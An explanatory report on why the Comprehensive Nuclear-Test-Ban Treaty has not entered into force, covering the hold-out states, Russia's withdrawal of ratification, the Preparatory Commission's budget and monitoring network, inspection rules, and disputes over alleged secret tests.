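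The American position alone cannot explain the timing of Russia's withdrawal. The United States had signed but not ratified the treaty for all 23 years that Russia's ratification stood. By 2023 Russia was at war in Ukraine and its relations with the United States had collapsed, so it had more reason to make a gesture that would alarm Western governments. The withdrawal was largely symbolic, since Article I had never bound Russia and its testing moratorium remained in place.

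According to *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025), about twenty delegations at the September 2025 conference of ratifying states expressed concern or regret over Russia's withdrawal of its ratification. In its final declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, the conference regretted a withdrawal "by one Annex 2 State" without naming Russia. Many non-aligned countries have been reluctant to criticize Russia for withdrawing, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira.

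### China

Chinese officials have praised the treaty since China signed it, but Kimball (2018), in *Revitalizing Diplomatic Efforts to Advance CTBT Entry Into Force*, concluded that China had made "a quiet decision" not to ratify until the United States did. Kimball saw no other serious political obstacle in Beijing. In 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had also judged China "very likely" to follow an American ratification.

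China has also cooperated more than a determined opponent would. It must host 12 monitoring stations, and the Commission certified the first in December 2016 and four more in 2017. In 2018 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called the treaty "an important pillar" of nuclear disarmament.

The claim that China would ratify if the United States did is an inference by outsiders, most of whom want the Senate to approve the treaty and so have a reason to believe it. It also predates the rapid growth of China's arsenal. The European Leadership Network cites satellite images of new construction at Lop Nur, China's test site, and notes doubts about how long China's testing moratorium will last. In February 2026, American officials accused China of a secret test in 2020, which China denies. While it is adding warheads, China might see more reason to keep the option of testing than it did in 2010. As early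 as 1996, Stephen Ledogar, the American negotiator, thought China was waiting for India.

### Egypt, Iran and Israel

Egypt, which belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), objects to the special position of nuclear-armed states. At the September 2025 conference it called for every state to join the NPT, which Israel never has, and for the nuclear-armed states to meet their duty to disarm. It said calls for the CTBT's entry into force were not viable unless governments dealt with these matters at the same time. It also said that putting all the states that have not ratified "on equal footing" was "not only illogical but counterproductive". Egypt also wants the Middle East to become a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

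Israel signed in 1996 and helped develop the monitoring system and the methods for on-site inspection. It told the 2025 conference that its ratification would depend on the regional situation and on a robust verification system in the Middle East. It complained that some of its neighbours had made no progress on building their stations or were not supplying data, and it accused Iran of blocking inspections by the Commission.

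Israel has also sought assurance of equal treatment within its regional group in the permanent organization. The CTBT divides the 51 seats on the Executive Council among six regions, and Israel's group, the Middle East and South Asia, has seven. The group also includes Iran and several Arab states that do not recognize Israel.

Iran's reasons are the least clear of the three. In 1999 Javad Zarif, then a deputy foreign minister, spoke in support of the treaty at the first conference of ratifying states. Kimball attributed Iran's inaction in 2018 to its preoccupation with the 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear programme. At the 2025 conference Iran used its right of reply to condemn Israel's accusations and called Israel's arsenal, which it put at nearly 200 warheads, the greatest obstacle to a nuclear-free Middle East. But Iran did not present this as a condition for ratifying.

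In 2016 Merav Zafary-Odiz, Israel's representative to the Commission, said that a moratorium on nuclear tests in the Middle East could lead Israel to ratify the CTBT. Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief, proposed that the remaining states in the region ratify the treaty, creating a zone free of nuclear tests. Neither of these smaller first steps would bring Israel into the NPT, which is what Egypt wants most.

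### India and Pakistan

India refused to sign in 1996 because the treaty included no timetable for disarmament and made entry into force depend on India. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Pakistan followed within weeks, and both then declared moratoria on testing. That September, as Kimball records, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the United Nations that India would not be one of the final obstacles to the treaty. He was willing to make India's moratorium legally binding, but he expected the other states listed under Article XIV to join "without conditions". Clinton said before the Senate vote that both India and Pakistan had indicated they were willing to sign.

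Neither India nor Pakistan signed. The American rejection of the treaty meant that Vajpayee would not get the most important ratification he had asked for, so it may have ended a real chance that India would sign. India may instead have been trying to soften the international reaction to its nuclear tests, and might have found another reason to delay.

India has since gained much of what it might have hoped to get by signing. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its members' controls on nuclear exports, exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The members acted on the understanding that India would keep its testing moratorium, and New Zealand said that a test would void the exemption. Kanwal Sibal, a former Indian foreign secretary, called the consequences of testing again "intolerable". The exemption therefore gives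 India a strong reason not to test but little reason to sign. Kimball wants governments to make signing and ratifying the treaty a condition of India's membership in the group.

Pakistan supports the treaty's aims and says it will not be the first in the region to resume testing, but its position depends on India's. In 2016 its foreign ministry offered India a two-country agreement not to test, which could bind both sides at once without waiting for the CTBT. Kimball faults Pakistan for not signing the treaty first. Signing first would carry little legal risk under Article XIV, but Pakistan would give up some of its leverage over India and might get nothing in return.

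### North Korea

North Korea conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 and is the only state to have tested this century. A senior North Korean official said at a conference in Moscow in 2012 that the treaty would contribute greatly to peace once it took effect. But he also said the country would keep strengthening its nuclear forces until the United States ended its "hostile policy" and the Korean peninsula had a lasting peace.

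In April 2018, during talks with South Korea and ahead of a summit with Trump, Kim Jong Un announced an end to nuclear tests and promised to join international efforts to halt them. Kimball thought at the time that this put North Korea's accession "within reach", but the country has not signed. The Arms Control Association told the 2025 conference that North Korea refused to discuss limits on its arsenal, and that China and Russia did not appear to have encouraged it to join. According to the European Leadership Network, Russia has complained of an "anti-DPRK tone" (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation).

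### Who is waiting for whom

| Hold-out state | What it wants or objects to | Whose decision could change its position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Senators doubted that the treaty would protect the arsenal or catch cheating; the Trump administration opposes ratification | Its own president and Senate |
| Russia | Equal standing with the United States | United States |
| China | States no condition openly | United States, according to outside analysts |
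| Pakistan | Equal obligations for India | India |
| India | Disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states; in 1998, ratification by the other listed states | Its own government, perhaps after China and the United States |
| Egypt | Israel's entry into the NPT, and disarmament | Israel and the nuclear-armed states |
| Israel | Working verification and better relations in the region | Its neighbours, especially Iran |
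| Iran | Complains of Israel's arsenal but sets no clear condition | Its own government, perhaps after Israel |
| North Korea | An end to American hostility and a peace settlement | United States, through a wider agreement |

An American ratification could lead more of the others to ratify than any other single decision. If Russia and China followed, 38 of the 44 states would have ratified. Kimball thinks China's failure to ratify has given India cover for not considering the matter seriously. If India joined after China, and Pakistan after India, the total would reach 40, though each step is less certain than the one before. Egypt, Iran, Israel and North Korea would still remain. Robert Floyd, who heads the Preparatory Commission, hopes that China, Russia and the United States might ratify together, according to European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation*.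 None of them would then have to go first, but the American government would have to want the treaty.

Egypt wants Israel to join the NPT, while Israel wants better monitoring and a calmer region, so the two cannot simply trade ratifications. North Korea's conditions concern its security dispute with the United States, so a Senate vote on the CTBT would not meet them.

Article XIV protects states that ratify early from being bound alone, as Pakistan and Britain pointed out during the negotiations, so fear of that cannot explain why these states wait. But ratifying early also brings no benefit, because rivals do not become bound in return. States can therefore withhold ratification as leverage in other disputes, such as those over Israel's arsenal or American policy in Korea, without losing any protection the treaty would otherwise give them.

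Restraint on testing similarly depends on other states, but a single government could end it. Trump justified his threat to test by accusing others of testing, and Russia has said that it will test if the United States does. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) reports that specialists agreed an American test would lead other countries to test too. The Arms Control Association expects that Russia would follow, probably along with North Korea and possibly China and India.

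### What Russia's withdrawal changed

Nine Annex 2 states have not ratified the CTBT as of 2026, the same number as in 2009. Indonesia ratified in 2012, but Russia later became the first state to withdraw its ratification. Until then, governments promoting the treaty could regard each ratification as permanent and concentrate on the remaining states.

The 2025 conference counted 35 ratifications and nine missing states, with Russia among the missing. A lawyer might argue that Russia met the condition in 2000 and cannot undo it, because Article XIV requires the deposit of ratifications and does not mention their withdrawal, but governments have not taken that view. In practice, the rule requires all 44 states to support the treaty at the same time. Russia's support lasted 23 years, long enough for almost any other treaty to take effect.

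Revoking its ratification was also easy for Russia. Once the CTBT is in force, a withdrawing state must give six months' notice under Article IX and name the extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. Russia had to do neither, because that article does not yet apply. It kept its seat on the Preparatory Commission and lost no legal protection, since the ban had never bound its rivals. The 35 listed states that have ratified could revoke their ratifications just as easily, although none has done so.

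## How does the Preparatory Commission run without a treaty in force?

The Preparatory Commission gets its authority from a resolution, CTBT/MSS/RES/1, that the treaty's signatories adopted in November 1996 (CTBTO, 1997). The resolution needed no ratifications, so the Commission could start work without waiting for the 44 that the treaty needs to enter into force. The resolution's annex still serves as the Commission's constitution. The Commission had a budget of about $139 million in 2025 and ended the year with a staff of 325.

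### What the signatories set up

The founding resolution gave the Commission legal personality, which allows it to own equipment, hire staff and conclude agreements with governments in its own name. In 2025, for example, it concluded an agreement with Indonesia on the monitoring stations there, and agreements with Cuba and Peru on tsunami warnings, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

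Under the resolution, the Commission appoints an Executive Secretary and runs a Provisional Technical Secretariat, which may employ only nationals of signatory states. Scientists from the United States and Iran, which have signed but not ratified the treaty, can therefore work there, but scientists from India and Pakistan, which have not signed, cannot.

The resolution requires the host country, Austria, to give the Commission, its staff and visiting delegates the privileges and immunities they need to work independently. Austria and the Commission concluded a seat agreement in 1997. The permanent organization will need its own headquarters agreement with Austria, and the Commission's tasks include drafting it.

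If the treaty enters into force, the Commission will continue for a few weeks, until the end of the first session of the Conference of the States Parties, and then transfer its assets, debts and functions to the CTBTO. The resolution that created the Commission sets no other end date and no procedure for closing it if the treaty never takes effect.

The Preparatory Commission started slowly. The resolution called for its first session within 60 days of the fiftieth signature, and since 71 states had signed on the opening day, the deadline was 23 November. The session opened at UN headquarters on 20 November (*First CTBTO Preparatory Commission meeting*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1996). Two days later the delegates suspended it without agreeing on a budget, a structure or personnel (Johnson, *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO*, 1996). The secretariat started work in Vienna on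 17 March 1997.

### Why the work could not wait

Article IV requires the verification system to be ready when the treaty enters into force. That happens 180 days after the last required ratification, which is far too little time to build several hundred stations, many of them in remote places. The signatories therefore assigned the Commission to build the system in advance.

The Commission has to be able to hand over a working system about six months after the last nine governments whose ratification is required have ratified the treaty, which may never happen. Because nobody knew when that would be, it could not wait until shortly beforehand to finish the stations. It also has to run the network to find out whether it works, since staff must test the instruments and learn to tell explosions from earthquakes.

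The resolution allows the Commission to spend the signatories' money on building the monitoring system and its data centre, and on operating them "provisionally as necessary" until they are formally commissioned. The signatories have kept the system running year after year. The Commission's budget for 2025 alone was almost twice what the negotiators had estimated for all the preparations, before adjusting for inflation.

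### The monitoring network

The completed International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities in 89 countries: 321 stations and 16 radionuclide laboratories. By the end of 2025 the Commission had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories, or 91 per cent of the total. Certification means that a facility meets the technical specifications and performance requirements. The stations fall into these groups:

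| Network | What it detects | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Shock waves, to supplement the primary stations | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | 80 | 73 |

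The plan includes 40 systems for detecting radioactive gases, which can escape from an underground explosion that traps the particles. The Commission had certified 26 of these systems. Of the 28 uncertified stations, eight were complete, two were under construction and five were under contract negotiation. Work on the other 13 had not started.

Progress on the last tenth of the network has been slow. In 2019 Carlson wrote that the system was 90 per cent complete and urged governments to persuade India to reinstate the facilities it had withdrawn. During 2025 the Commission certified only one more station, an infrasound station in China.

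The unfinished network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. In October 2026, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that the system and its data centre were more effective than the treaty's negotiators had envisioned.

### Who sends the data, and who receives it

Stations send their measurements to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which processes and analyses them. Any state that has signed the treaty is entitled to both the measurements and the results, whether or not it has ratified, and usually gets them through its National Data Centre. The Commission trains staff for these centres and supplies equipment to countries that lack it.

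The Commission also relies on the consent of the countries that host the stations. It negotiates an agreement with each one on matters such as maintenance and upgrades. These agreements recognize the Commission's immunities and exempt it from taxes and customs duties. By the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed an agreement, and 42 were in force.

Stations can operate without an agreement in force with the host country, and many do. Only 30 of the 337 facilities lacked certification, so at least 59 countries host a certified one, and at least 17 of those have no agreement in force. The lack of an agreement makes the work more awkward, since slow customs clearance can delay spare parts that a station needs to keep running. In 2025 the Commission delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries. It also had contracts for testing or continuing work at 151 stations, nearly half of the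 planned number.

Even the certified stations belong to a monitoring system that states have not yet formally established. Under the resolution, the Commission must report on the system's readiness to the first Conference of the States Parties, which would then take the steps needed to establish it. The UN Security Council gave the provisional system political support in 2016, recognizing that the monitoring contributed to regional stability "even absent entry into force of the Treaty".

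### Members and decisions

Every signatory has one representative in the Commission, which usually holds two regular plenary sessions a year to set policy. Working Group A prepares decisions on the budget and administration, and Working Group B deals with verification. An Advisory Group examines financial matters. The plenary elects a chairperson for each year, and Raimonds Oškalns of Latvia holds the post in 2026.

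The resolution asks members to decide by consensus. If they cannot agree, the chairperson postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries to broker a compromise. After that, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide substantive matters, and a simple majority can decide procedural ones. No member has a veto, unlike in the Conference on Disarmament, where India could block the treaty text. Members still prefer to avoid a vote. In June 2026 the European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session* (2026) called for "consensus on the 2027 budget".

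The six required states that have signed the treaty but not ratified it take part in all of this work. At the same session, Iran, one of the six, expressed "strong support" for the treaty (Iran, 2026). The regional group that includes Iran and Israel had again nominated no one for vice-chair, which the EU regretted.

Russia withdrew its ratification but remains a signatory, so it keeps its seat in the Commission, its access to data and its obligation to pay. The annual report gives the date of Russia's signature and leaves the space for ratification blank, as it does for China and the United States. Russia lost influence only in the conferences on entry into force, where it no longer takes part in the consensus.

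### Dues and lost votes

The signatories share the Commission's costs every year according to the United Nations scale, which depends mainly on the size of each country's economy. The 1996 resolution adjusts the scale because the two organizations have different members. The EU describes paying these dues as a legal obligation, so at least some governments treat the resolution as binding on this point even though the treaty is not in force.

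A member that has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving the request for payment loses its vote until it does. The Commission can let the member vote anyway if the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. The resolution sets no other penalty.

Losing its vote may not trouble a large member much. By May 2007 the United States had lost its voting rights over unpaid dues, according to The Washington Times (2007). Most of the political appointees working on the issue appeared unconcerned, noting that the United States would still receive data from the stations as a signatory. Some intelligence officials and civil servants worried more that the network might suffer if the United States did not pay, because it had no access to sensitive places in Iran and China and needed the Commission to build stations there. Since a signatory receives the data even if it neither ratifies nor pays,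 it may have less reason to do either.

### Preparing for thirty years

The Commission held its 66th session in June 2026, but its work still follows the plan for a short transition. Its formal tasks include drafting an agenda for the first Conference of the States Parties and preparing a budget for the permanent organization's first year. Its manuals for operating the stations remain drafts until the Conference adopts them. If the Commission learns from experience that the treaty's list of monitoring facilities needs changing, it can only recommend the change to the Conference's first session.

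At the end of 2025, all of the secretariat's 325 staff had fixed-term contracts. In 2026 the Executive Secretary appointed a new director of human resources for three years. About two-thirds of the staff worked on verification, including 103 at the data centre, 78 on the monitoring stations and 33 on on-site inspection. The Commission planned a large inspection exercise in Namibia for 2026, its first since 2014, although inspectors cannot carry out real inspections until the treaty takes effect.

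The monitoring equipment has aged while the treaty has remained out of force. The Commission repeatedly extended the life of major equipment to put off replacing it, but according to the annual report, it is "not viable" to keep operating equipment past its useful life. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support during 2025. The Commission made urgent purchases in 18 cases and dealt with long-running gaps in the data from several facilities. It also contracted for repairs to part of HA8, a hydroacoustic station, and had to consider the supply of undersea cable and suitable ships for the work.

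In 2023 the secretariat proposed a two-stage plan for maintaining the network. The first stage covered 2024 and 2025. During 2025 the secretariat gave the signatories costed options for the second stage, including some for the auxiliary seismic stations. In a speech in August 2026, Robert Floyd called for sustained funding to maintain the network (Floyd, 2026).

### The 2026 budget

In November 2025, when repairs were becoming more urgent, the signatories adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 with zero nominal growth, which keeps spending at the same cash amount even if prices rise. Working Group A had recommended it, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the Sixty-Fifth Session* (2025). The 2026 budget is $139.3 million, the same as for 2025. The Commission budgets partly in dollars and partly in euros, and this total counts one euro as one dollar.

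Members have also been slower to pay. By the end of 2025 the Commission had collected 84.3 per cent of that year's dollar dues and 83.5 per cent of its euro dues, compared with 95.4 and 93.4 per cent a year earlier. The unpaid 2025 dues came to roughly $22 million.

The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 95 states that had paid their 2026 dues in full by 23 August and 27 that had paid in part. The other 66 signatories are on neither list. Among the hold-outs that belong to the Commission, Egypt and Israel had paid in full, China and Russia had paid in part, and Iran and the United States had paid nothing towards 2026.

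These lists do not show that a country has refused to pay, because many payments arrive late in the year. In 2025, 104 states had paid in full by the end of December. But a long delay in the American contribution would matter because of its size. An older Exchange Monitor report put it at roughly $32 million a year, which would be more than a fifth of the current budget. The United States did continue some cooperation in 2025, when it was among the countries that made voluntary or in-kind contributions.

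The Commission has covered part of the gap with money from its $26.1 million cash surplus for 2022 and 2023. Member states gave up their claim to $12.4 million of the surplus, and $9.9 million of that went to maintaining the monitoring network. This one-time money helped the Commission operate on the frozen budget in 2026.

At the June 2026 session, the EU shared the Advisory Group's concern about how the frozen budget would affect the network's upkeep and asked the secretariat to present its contingency plans. Members had not yet agreed on an updated 2027 budget, and Working Group A had asked for a new version. The secretariat presented one in July, and the EU supported it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). The EU has given the Commission more than €36 million in voluntary contributions since 2006,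 only about a quarter of one year's budget.

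## What is missing while the treaty is not in force?

The Preparatory Commission can detect a nuclear explosion, but it cannot send inspectors to the site, decide whether a state broke the ban or organize a response. The treaty gives those powers to the permanent organization, which will exist only once the treaty enters into force. Of the four parts of the verification system in Article IV, only the monitoring network is running. The other three are consultation and clarification between states, on-site inspections, and confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about large chemical explosions that seismometers might mistake for nuclear ones. The table compares the treaty's provisions, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, with what states have now.

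| | Once the treaty is in force | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on explosions | Article I binds every party | Moratoria, and legal duties whose reach lawyers dispute |
| Stations and data | Parties must set up their stations and supply the data | Host states choose whether to cooperate |
| Clarification | A party must answer another party's question within 48 hours | States can ask, but nobody has to answer |
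| On-site inspection | The 51-member Executive Council can order one with 30 votes | Exercises only |
| Judging a suspected violation | The Council examines it and can set the state a deadline to put it right | Each government judges for itself |
| Response | The Conference can suspend a party's rights, recommend collective measures or go to the UN | Individual governments and the UN Security Council |

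The lack of a binding ban matters mainly for the nine states that have nuclear weapons. As Carlson pointed out in 2019, the Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbids its 185 non-nuclear-weapon members to acquire such weapons, and therefore to test them. If one of them came under suspicion, the IAEA could investigate without the CTBT. The Partial Test Ban Treaty still forbids six of the nine (Britain, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States) to test in the atmosphere, in space or under water. But no treaty in force clearly forbids any of the nine to test underground on its own territory, although the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty caps the size of American and Russian tests.

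States also have no duty to supply the monitoring network with data, which Article IV would require if the treaty were in force. According to Carlson, some members of the Commission have questioned whether preparing for entry into force should include routine data sharing. He thinks it must, because governments can learn to use the system only by working with data on real events from many stations. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile test range released radiation, several Russian stations stopped sending data. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that supplying it was voluntary.

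### How an on-site inspection would work

Only a party to the treaty could request an inspection, and only on another party's territory or in an area outside any state's control, such as the high seas. The party would have to base its request on data from the monitoring network, technical information it had gathered itself, or both.

The deadlines are short because the evidence fades. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can leak from an underground explosion, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. The Director-General would have to pass the request to the suspected state within six hours and ask it for an explanation, due within 72 hours. The Executive Council would have to vote within 96 hours of receiving the request, and inspectors would have to arrive within six days of it.

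Summers and Bramnik's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)* puts the largest possible search area at 1,000 square kilometres, 20 times the 50 square kilometres that worried Richard Lugar. The inspectors would start with the least intrusive methods and could drill only if a majority of the Council approved. They would have 60 days, which the Council could extend by up to 70. The inspected state could restrict access to sensitive places, but it would have to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it was complying. The inspectors would report what they found, and the Council would decide whether the state had broken the ban.

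The treaty also protects states from harassment. If the Council judged an inspection request frivolous or abusive, it could make the requesting state pay for the preparations, suspend its right to make such requests, or bar it from the Council for a time.

The Commission cannot do any of this now because only parties have a duty to admit inspectors. It could look at a site only if the government there invited it. Carlson suggested asking North Korea for an invitation to the test site it says it has dismantled. In a CTBTO (2025) announcement, Robert Floyd explained why the network alone is not enough: "the final confirmation must still come from what is found on the ground."

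In the meantime, the Commission rehearses inspections. It held its first two large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. The third ran in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Floyd told Kommersant that experts from more than 60 countries took part, including Russia. The organizers planted evidence without using any nuclear material. One team played the inspectors, while others played the inspected state and the governments that had requested the inspection. Such an exercise can reveal faults in equipment and procedures, but it can't show how a government with something to hide would treat the inspectors.

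### North Korea's test of October 2006

North Korea's first nuclear test shows how much governments can do without the treaty in force. North Korea announced the test on 3 October 2006 and exploded a device at 01:35 UTC on 9 October. The monitoring network was then about two-thirds complete, according to UNIDIR's *CTBT* (2006), a collection of articles from the UN's disarmament research institute. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion, although its yield was below one kiloton (the equivalent of 1,000 tonnes of TNT).

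All 176 states that had signed the treaty were entitled to the measurements and to the data centre's analysis. North Korea, India and Pakistan had not signed, so they were not entitled to either. The secretariat supplied data and left governments to judge the event. Tibor Tóth, its head at the time, had written a few months earlier that such judgments were "the prerogative of the member states".

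Seismic data can show that an explosion took place, but radioactive material is needed to prove that it was nuclear. The first public proof came from the United States, which announced on 16 October that its own equipment had found radioactive debris in air samples taken five days earlier. The network's evidence came about two weeks after the test, when a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada measured raised levels of xenon-133 that were consistent with a release from North Korea.

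On 14 October 2006, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718, which expressed concern at North Korea's "claim" to have tested a weapon. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures. It demanded that North Korea conduct no further tests and restricted trade with the country in heavy weapons, nuclear-related goods and luxury items. North Korea had announced the test itself, and none of the five permanent members wanted to protect it, so the Council could act without proof from inspectors.

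The CTBT's bodies would have added little to the response to North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. Under Article XIV, the treaty could not have been in force in 2006 unless North Korea had ratified it. Under a looser rule, it might have been in force without North Korea, but North Korea would then have had no duty to admit inspectors or answer questions within 48 hours, and no treaty rights for the Conference to suspend. At most, the treaty's bodies could have passed their findings to the United Nations, where the Security Council was already acting.

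The treaty would have made more difference if North Korea had been a party. The test would then have breached Article I, and other parties could have recommended collective measures in response. But North Korea could also have withdrawn on six months' notice under Article IX and then tested, much as it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003.

### The accusations against China and Russia

An inspection would matter more when a government denies having tested. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, said that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, had concealed it by "decoupling", and was preparing further tests. Decoupling means exploding the device inside an underground cavity, which weakens the seismic waves (Piotrowski, 2026, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*). Eleven days later another official, Christopher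 Yeaw, put the event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude at about 2.75 (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The American evidence came from a remote seismic station in Kazakhstan (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

Floyd responded twice. In a statement on the day of the accusation, he said that the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this (CTBTO, 2026). In a second statement on 17 February, he said that the network had recorded two very small seismic events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The coordinates he gave are about 60 kilometres apart. He added that both events were far too weak for anyone to establish their cause from this data alone.

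The two statements are compatible, because the network had recorded a disturbance that nobody could identify as a nuclear test. They look contradictory side by side, as they appear in JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), an analysis from a Japanese research institute. Failing to identify a test is not evidence that China did not conduct one. But on 11 February, between the two statements, the Chinese ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the first one to refute the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

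The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. An explosion in a cavity could be larger than that and still look small from a distance. In October 2025, when Donald Trump ordered new tests, Floyd said in a CTBTO (2025) statement that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". His later statements show that this claim was too broad.

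If the treaty had been in force in June 2020, the United States could have demanded an explanation from China within 48 hours and an inspection within days. It might not have won the 30 votes needed for an inspection based on a magnitude 2.75 tremor. Inspectors might also have found nothing, since the American account includes a containment vessel that could have trapped radioactive gases. But all parties would have received the report of any inspection, and refusing to admit the inspectors would itself have breached the treaty.

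China and the United States can now only repeat their claims. According to a briefing by VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, the Commission cannot pursue the accusation without inspections and a formal clarification procedure, and the passing of time makes the matter harder to settle. Other governments have reason to want independent evidence, because DiNanno made the accusation immediately after mentioning Trump's order to resume testing.

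The accusation against Russia is vaguer. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in September 2026 that the United States had accused Russia and China of very low-yield tests. Both countries deny it. Floyd's two statements cover only the event of 22 June 2020.

According to Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states all understand the treaty to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Such a reaction can release very little energy, so a state could break the ban with an experiment far too small for the monitoring network to identify. Even inspectors might struggle to prove a violation if the experiment took place inside a sealed vessel.

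Some partial remedies do not require the treaty to be in force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe one another's underground experiments. Experts from non-governmental organizations had proposed similar measures in 2005, and some governments had called them premature.

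The United States is also trying to improve its own detection methods. On 30 September 2026 it set off an underground chemical explosion to help it detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

### Article 18 and its limits

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state must not defeat the "object and purpose" of a treaty that it has signed or ratified, even before the treaty enters into force. The five nuclear-weapon states agreed in a joint statement in September 2016 that any nuclear explosion would defeat the purpose of the test ban. In the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a group of non-governmental organizations therefore argues that all the treaty's signatories are already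 legally bound not to test.

One weakness of the argument is that it does not apply to India, North Korea or Pakistan, which have not signed. Another is that a signatory that has not ratified can end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. Both Trump administrations came close to doing so when they declined to seek ratification, but they left open whether a later government might seek it.

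Russia's position is similarly unclear. It gave up its consent to be bound when it withdrew its ratification, but it says it remains a signatory, so the duty should still apply.

For states that have ratified, the duty lasts only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed", a phrase the Convention does not define. The delay has now lasted thirty years. Carlson argued in 2019, when it was 22 years, that time alone does not make a delay undue. In his view, a delay is undue if it frustrates the treaty's purpose or makes the treaty irrelevant. He thought this delay was doing neither, because most nuclear-armed states had stopped testing, the monitoring network was running and the ratifying states were still meeting to promote the treaty. This reasoning would be much weaker if one of the major powers tested again.

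The United States has signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. It accepts that many of the Convention's provisions bind all states as customary law, but does not say whether Article 18 is one of them. At a Senate hearing in September 2016, a former senior official said that the Senate had refused to approve the Convention partly because Article 18 would weaken its power to decide which obligations the country accepts. Carlson also noted that the 2016 joint statement reflected the policy of the Obama administration, which its successor might not share. Even if Article 18 binds a state, it provides no inspectors and no body to decide whether the state has complied.

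### Resolution 2310 and the moratoria

The Security Council adopted resolution 2310 in September 2016, for the treaty's twentieth anniversary, with 14 votes in favour and Egypt abstaining. Forty-two states sponsored it, including Israel. The Council called on the remaining hold-outs to ratify, urged all states to support the Commission with money and expertise, and encouraged those hosting stations to send data "on a testing and provisional basis". It took note of the joint statement by the five nuclear-weapon states.

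Supporters value resolution 2310 as the Security Council's first on the CTBT itself and as a restatement of the norm against testing. But the Council only urged and encouraged states. It did not order them to stop testing, as it had ordered North Korea to do. Seven years earlier, in resolution 1887, the Council had asked all states to refrain from testing. North Korea has tested four times since that request, most recently in September 2017, almost a year after resolution 2310. Republicans in Washington also strongly opposed the attempt to strengthen the treaty through the United Nations, which they saw as a way round the Senate.

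The moratoria have been more effective than the resolutions. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, China and France in 1996, and India and Pakistan in 1998. In 2006 Arundhati Ghose, who as India's ambassador had blocked the treaty in Geneva, argued in UNIDIR's collection for maintaining the moratorium as a de facto test ban, which would leave India free of the treaty while testing stopped. Nancy Gallagher, an American arms control scholar, argued in the same collection that many American supporters of the treaty had grown passive because they wrongly believed the norm against testing already provided the treaty's main security benefits.

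A government can end its testing moratorium without notice or explanation. The five nuclear-weapon states acknowledged in 2016 that their moratoria lacked the "permanent legally binding effect" of a treaty in force. Trump's announcement in October 2025 showed how quickly a president can call a moratorium into question.

### Is there already a customary ban?

A rule can bind states without a treaty if it has become customary international law. For that to happen, states must generally follow the rule and do so because they believe the law requires it. A customary ban on testing would bind India, North Korea and Pakistan as well as the signatories.

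Those who see such a ban emerging can cite the practice of the nuclear-armed states, of which only North Korea has tested this century. They can also cite the treaty's 188 signatures and a 2014 declaration, endorsed by 104 states including the five nuclear-weapon states, that the moratorium had become "a de facto international norm". North Korea's tests do not necessarily count against a rule, because governments condemned them as violations.

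The second requirement is harder to meet because most nuclear-armed states present their restraint as a policy they chose and could change. The 2014 declaration itself described the norm as fragile without entry into force, and in 2018 the United States reserved the right to test if its arsenal required it. Carlson concluded in 2019 that states generally opposed testing but a customary ban was probably not yet firmly established.

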